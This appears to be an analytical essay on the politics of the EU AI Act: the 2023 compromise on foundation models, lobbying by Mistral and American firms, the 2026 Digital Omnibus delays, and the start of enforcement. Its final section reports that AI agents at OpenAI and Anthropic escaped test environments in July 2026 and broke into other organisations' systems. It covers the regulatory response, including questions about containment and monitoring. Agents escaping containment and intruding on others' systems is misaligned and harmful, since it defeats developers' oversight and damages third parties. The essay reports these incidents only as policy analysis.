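On 20 November, the Commission proposed a compromise text that kept stricter duties for the most powerful models and took the idea of model cards from the three governments. Wang reports that the text set the threshold for these duties at 10^26 floating-point operations of training computation. The final trilogue opened on 6 December, and the negotiators reached agreement on the night of 8 to 9 December, after about 36 hours of talks. They lowered the threshold to 10^25, which extended the stricter duties to more models, so Wang is wrong to treat the change as a further retreat by Parliament.

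The table compares the outcome with the two opposing positions. The last column follows Verfassungsblog's *Examining the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), which describes the final duties.

| Duty | Parliament, June 2023 | Three governments, November 2023 | The Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stricter tier | None: full duties for all foundation models | None: light duties for all | Yes, presumed above 10^25 operations |
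| Documentation | Extensive, with instructions for firms building on the model | Model card | Technical file for the AI Office on request, and information for firms building on the model |
| Finding and reducing risks | All makers | Left to codes of conduct, with some test results on the card | Only makers of models with systemic risk |
| Quality of training data | Only data that meets governance standards | No specific duty | Makers describe the data but have no general quality duty |
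| Copyright | Disclose protected training material | No specific duty | Copyright policy and public summary of training data |
| Open models | No exemption | No exemption proposed | Exempt from documentation, unless they pose systemic risk |
| Sanctions | Fines | None at first | Fines |

Parliament gave way on the duties that would have burdened ordinary model makers most. A company below the threshold has to describe its model, but has no duty under these rules to make it less biased or more reliable. The exemption for open models suited Mistral, which published its models for others to use. The three governments accepted that the Act would regulate models, in two tiers and with fines. They also failed to exempt their companies from summarizing their training data, although Mensch had spoken against disclosure.

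How much Parliament lost depends on how many models exceed the computation threshold for the strict tier. In March 2024, Corporate Europe Observatory counted only one, GPT-4. Developers keep using more computation, so more models exceed the threshold each year unless the Commission raises it.

Both startups were content, with Mensch telling Le Monde that the final Act was "perfectly manageable for us" and Andrulis saying the current version was fine. The German government was still hesitating in January 2024, which surprised the country's AI industry. KI Bundesverband (2024), the German AI association, disliked parts of the text, including its definition of AI, but warned that if the Act failed, months of uncertainty could do more damage. The member states' ambassadors approved the text on 2 February.

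### Were the startups a front for American companies?

Later that month, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which would invest €15 million and offer Mistral's models on its servers. Mistral had warned of dependence on America and had won its concessions only weeks earlier. Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that the startups had done Big Tech's "dirty work". It cited the journalist Luca Bertuzzi, who reported that people involved in the negotiations had noticed Microsoft, Google and others lobbying less towards the end. Green members of Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had been a front for Microsoft. MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* confirmed that Mistral was negotiating the partnership while it lobbied.

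The overlap is a good reason for stricter disclosure rules, but it is weak evidence that Mistral was acting for Microsoft, because the two wanted different things. In October 2023 Microsoft accepted documentation duties for all foundation models and asked for stricter requirements on the most advanced ones. The Spanish chair also proposed a stricter tier that month, and the three governments then rejected binding rules for any foundation model. The governments' paper was closer to the position of Google, which also opposed a stricter tier. Mistral also had its own motive, because a young company with 22 employees would have found Parliament's duties much harder to meet than Microsoft would. The American companies benefited from the lighter duties and may have been glad to let a French startup make the argument, but that doesn't require a secret arrangement.

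Haziyev argues that governments were pursuing their own industrial policy. He traces France's position to a tradition of state-led technology and a wish to depend less on American and Chinese companies. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French digital minister, thought Parliament's position would stop European firms from building competitive generative AI. Haziyev sees Germany as more cautious and more concerned with legal clarity. The Rome statement supports his industrial policy explanation, because the ministers also discussed venture capital, access to computing power and a European consortium to build foundation models. Italy's involvement supports it too, since neither startup was Italian.

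National traditions change slowly, so they do not by themselves explain why the three governments changed course within weeks. France had the same tradition in 2022, when it drafted rules for general-purpose systems. By late 2023, ChatGPT had made these models commercially important, and France and Germany each had a company to protect. The governments probably already wanted national champions, and the startups told them which rules to oppose.

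### Why small companies persuaded governments

Wang asks why two small firms succeeded where multinationals had failed. American companies had lobbied intensively before June 2023, but Parliament still adopted strict duties. The startups entered the debate that summer, and by December the negotiators had dropped many of those duties. Wang finds little difference between the two groups' arguments, since both warned that regulation would damage Europe's competitiveness. He attributes the startups' success to their privileged access to their own governments, greater credibility as sources of technical information and closer fit with European values such as technological sovereignty.

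The point about values is persuasive. When Google warns that a law will hurt European innovation, a minister can discount it as self-interest. Mistral was just as self-interested, but the French government also wanted it to succeed.

Wang's evidence on access is weaker. He found few public records of multinationals lobbying national governments over the Act and inferred that the startups had access the multinationals lacked. But national governments disclose far fewer of their meetings than the Commission does, and the Swedish papers show that Meta was sending them detailed amendments. Timing alone also doesn't show that the startups caused Parliament's concessions, since Parliament had already dropped its plan for high-risk status before the startups appeared, and concessions are normal in a trilogue.

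The champions did less well than the law's critics had hoped. Fortune's *Mistral’s secret powerbroker keeps Europe’s AI hopes alive* reported in January 2025 that well-funded startups in Germany and Britain had struggled or stopped making major models, which left Mistral nearly alone. The Act's duties for general-purpose models only took effect that August, so compliance costs can't explain the failures, though the prospect of regulation may have put off some investors. Mensch later called the regulation "workable" and said it wasn't Europe's biggest problem, according to MLex's *EU's AI regulation is far from ideal but is 'workable'*. When the French inquiry asked O in May 2026 where Europe had gone wrong in digital technology, he named financing first.

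## How was innovation set against safety in Brussels?

The open letter that Cédric O helped start in June 2023 warned about regulation, but in 2026 he put financing first. The claim that rules would make Europe lose its AI industry outlasted the negotiations over the AI Act and helped produce the Digital Omnibus, which postponed much of the Act in 2026. That summer, AI agents broke into other organisations' computer systems, which gave the Commission a reason to enforce the part of the Act that the Omnibus had left unchanged.

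### The argument that rules drive AI away

The argument depends on three claims: that compliance costs enough to change what companies build, that the cost hurts European companies more than their rivals, and that lighter rules would let the Europeans catch up.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, estimated that the Act would cost the EU economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. *Innovation or irrelevance*, by SOMO, a Dutch group that investigates multinational companies, notes that Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft help to fund the think tank's parent organisation. The parent replied that its funders do not decide its conclusions. The estimated cost is about €6 billion a year, or less than 0.04% of the EU's output. The predicted fall in AI investment would be much more serious. The estimate predates ChatGPT and the rules for general-purpose models,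 and nobody can check it against experience yet because the high-risk rules still do not apply.

The Act applies to anyone who sells in the EU, so OpenAI has the same duties there as Mistral, but the burden is uneven. Much of the cost of documenting and testing a product is the same for a company with 22 employees as for one with 200,000. An American startup can also grow at home before it has to deal with EU law, while a European one usually starts under it. This part of the argument is convincing, but it supports relief for small companies more than a delay for everyone.

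In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, gave the argument official weight. His report for the Commission on European competitiveness criticised over-regulation and cited the AI Act as a key example. SOMO objects that Draghi heard from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft but from only one consumer organisation. A bigger problem is that the Act had entered into force a month earlier and none of its duties applied yet, so it could have discouraged companies only through their expectations of it. Investors do act on expectations, but it is hard to tell how much of Europe's lag those expectations explain.

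### Capital, customers and suppliers

In his report, Draghi also called for at least €750 billion of additional investment a year and blamed Europe's fragmented markets as well as regulation. A French startup expanding into Germany has to deal with another language, tax system and set of public buyers, while an American one can reach more than 300 million people in English.

Kaltheuner and Saari (2026), in *How Europe Can Escape a Captured AI Ecosystem*, doubt that more capital would be enough either. They argue that even when European AI companies succeed, much of the value goes to American AI developers and cloud providers, which are both their suppliers and competitors. Nvidia bought Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and the German translation company DeepL partnered with Amazon's cloud business. A well-funded European startup would still have to rent American computing power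 and could still be bought by an American company. Kaltheuner and Saari want Europe to make the market more open so that customers can switch suppliers, but admit they have no single solution. Their analysis explains why deregulation might achieve little, but it doesn't show that the AI Act is harmless, because a company can suffer from both paperwork and dependence on American suppliers.

Henna Virkkunen promised in 2025 that the Code of Practice would bring no "extra burden", but she has since argued for regulation. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that she told a conference that pro-innovation rules build the trust on which innovation depends. This is plausible for cautious buyers such as hospitals and banks, which may avoid a product until somebody can vouch for it. The effect is as hard to measure as the cost of compliance, since buyers have not seen the high-risk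 rules at work either. It also depends on enforcement, because buyers have little reason to trust a product if nobody checks that it follows the rules.

### Two meanings of safety

People in this debate use "safety" for two aims. The first, which the Act's rules on high-risk systems serve, is to protect people's health and rights when organisations use AI for everyday purposes, such as choosing job applicants, marking exams or running a machine. The second is to control the most capable general-purpose models, and the rules on systemic risk are meant to keep criminals from using these models for large cyberattacks and to keep the models from acting on their own in ways their makers didn't intend.

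A biased hiring tool does not need an advanced model, and it may harm people one at a time for years without anyone noticing. A failure to control a very capable model is more likely to make headlines. The two sets of rules also affect different companies. The high-risk rules apply to manufacturers, banks, employers and software firms across Europe, while the systemic-risk rules bind a few developers, most of them American, so complaints about the cost to European industry are mostly about the high-risk rules.

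Those rules were also harder to put into practice. The EU modelled them on product safety law, which leaves technical details to private standard-setting bodies. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory told SOMO that the EU had never used such standards for fundamental rights. Engineers cannot specify how fair a hiring tool must be in the way they specify the load a lift must carry.

### The Digital Omnibus

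The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the standards were not ready when the Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025. This was a better reason for a delay than the innovation argument, because the standards were meant to tell companies how to comply.

Robert Habeck asked for "innovation-friendly" rules in 2023, while the law was still under negotiation. After the EU adopted it, Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, wanted to go beyond a delay and take industrial products out of the law. He called EU rules a "corset" on industrial AI. With German backing, the centre-right in Parliament proposed that machinery and medical devices should only have to comply with the laws for their own sectors.

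This argument has some merit. Medical device law already requires makers of surgical robots to prove that their products are safe, and a second set of requirements may duplicate the first. But sector laws can leave out problems specific to AI, such as poor training data. The Social Democrats, Merz's coalition partner, opposed the plan. The day before the talks meant to settle the matter, their group in the German parliament sent its European colleagues a letter headed "VERY URGENT!". It warned of inconsistent rules and gaps in protection, and said the changes would help foreign companies more than European ones. Several member states and the centre-left in Parliament also opposed the plan, and the talks collapsed in late April 2026, as Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101* recounts from reports in Politico and Euractiv.

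The negotiators had little time left, because the high-risk rules would have taken effect in August without a deal. On 7 May they agreed on the following dates.

| Rule | Earlier date | New date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-risk systems in areas such as employment and education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Assessments of the effect on fundamental rights, which some users of high-risk systems must carry out | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
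| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on systems that make sexual images of people without their consent | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Commission enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The delay therefore applies almost entirely to rules that protect people in everyday uses of AI. The new ban, by contrast, adds protection against child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. It covers tools designed to make such images, but a provider also breaks it if its system lacks adequate safeguards and such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result.

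Merz got part of what he wanted. According to Lexgo, AI in machinery is now exempt from the full high-risk rules and subject to only a few provisions of the AI Act. Medical devices and other products remain subject to both the AI Act and their own sector's law. The EU can set aside some AI Act requirements for them, but only where the sector's law gives at least equal protection. Negotiators also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", so a feature that only makes a product faster or more convenient no longer counts as high-risk unless its failure would endanger someone.

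Medium-sized companies got simpler documentation and lower fines, which fits the argument about fixed costs better than a general delay does. Another concession could discourage innovation, because high-risk systems already on the market when the rules take effect are exempt until their design changes significantly. Nobody has yet defined a significant change. A company could start selling a hiring tool in November 2027 and keep it exempt for years by making only minor changes.

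The Omnibus will not be a clean test of the innovation argument, because it removed a cost that companies expected but were not yet paying. If European AI investment grows before 2028, the cause could as easily be cheaper computing power or more public money.

### Who pressed for lighter rules

According to SOMO, Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than €35 million on influencing EU technology rules in 2025. In the first half of that year, Big Tech companies met senior Commission staff more than once per working day on average, and AI was the most common subject. The technology industry as a whole spent €151 million on lobbying in 2025, 55% more than in 2021, according to a study by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl cited in *AI firms flex lobbying muscle on both side of Atlantic* (Rojas, 2026).

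Andersen (2026), in *Big Tech satsar miljoner på att påverka EU*, cites a Financial Times count of meetings with the Commission and Parliament since the 2024 European election. Google had 302, Apple 257 and Amazon 239, each more than any single European company. These counts cover every subject, from app stores to advertising, not just the AI Act.

SOMO presents the Omnibus as a result of Big Tech's persistence. Its account of the AI Act needs some caution, because it says that the self-regulation proposed by France, Germany and Italy "prevailed" in 2023, while the Act contains binding duties for general-purpose models, backed by fines. American companies did benefit from the delay, since many sell software for high-risk uses. But the dispute that broke up the April talks was about machinery and medical devices, which matter much more to German manufacturers than to Google or Meta.

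European industry has since organised itself better. In June 2026 the chief executives of Airbus, ASML, Ericsson, Mistral, Nokia, SAP and Siemens formed a standing group with direct access to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. They want the EU to cut rules faster, rethink its merger policy and build European champions, according to Stan (2026), in *Europe's biggest tech CEOs form lobby group to von der Leyen*. Their interest in mergers suggests they too see size as part of Europe's problem. News of the group came more than six weeks after the May agreement, so it is better evidence of what companies will ask for next than of why the Omnibus passed.

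That month the Commission also chose Jim Hagemann Snabe, who has chaired Siemens' supervisory board, as its special envoy for industrial AI. Euronews' *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions* (2026) reported doubts about the choice. The envoy needs to know industry, but Siemens makes industrial equipment and has a direct interest in how the EU treats AI in machinery.

### Enforcement after the summer incidents

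In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents (models set up to carry out tasks on their own) had got out of test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. These were failures to control very capable models, and the Omnibus had not postponed the rules on that kind of safety.

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August. The rules had already applied to the models' makers for a year, but the Commission could not punish violations. Now it can demand access to a model and restrict its availability on the market, according to Borak (2026), in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts*. It can also question staff, order changes and fine a company up to 3% of its annual sales. The AI Office has said it would rather begin with "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers if these fail,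 according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication.

OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relays an October Euronews report that called the cases the first test of the Act's limits. The AI Office asked, among other things, whether the companies run their models in environments the models can't break out of, and how they monitor the models' use. In November the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed afterwards, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

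The Act may not cover the incidents. It generally exempts research and testing before a model's release, and both incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers think the Commission has no power over them. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, a think tank, had argued in the spring that the Act covers the cyber risks of the most capable models throughout their development, if the maker plans to offer them in the EU. If so, a company could break the law by failing to assess what its model might do during a test. A broad exemption would leave the public unprotected when developers know least about a new model. But heavy penalties for accidents in testing could lead companies to test less or report less of what they find.

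Axel Voss criticised the Commission after the incidents, saying enforcement of the Act was "not on the level" he would like. Voss belongs to Merz's party and had opposed high-risk status for ChatGPT in 2023. These positions are compatible, because a politician can want fewer duties for ordinary software and stricter control of the few models that could cause large-scale damage.

The safety unit of the Commission's AI Office had only about 40 staff in September, according to a New York Times report that Uuk summarises. In an open letter in November, three policy groups, two members of Parliament and several researchers pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build up its capacity to check those declarations, including how much computation a company used and how its models performed in tests.

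In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).
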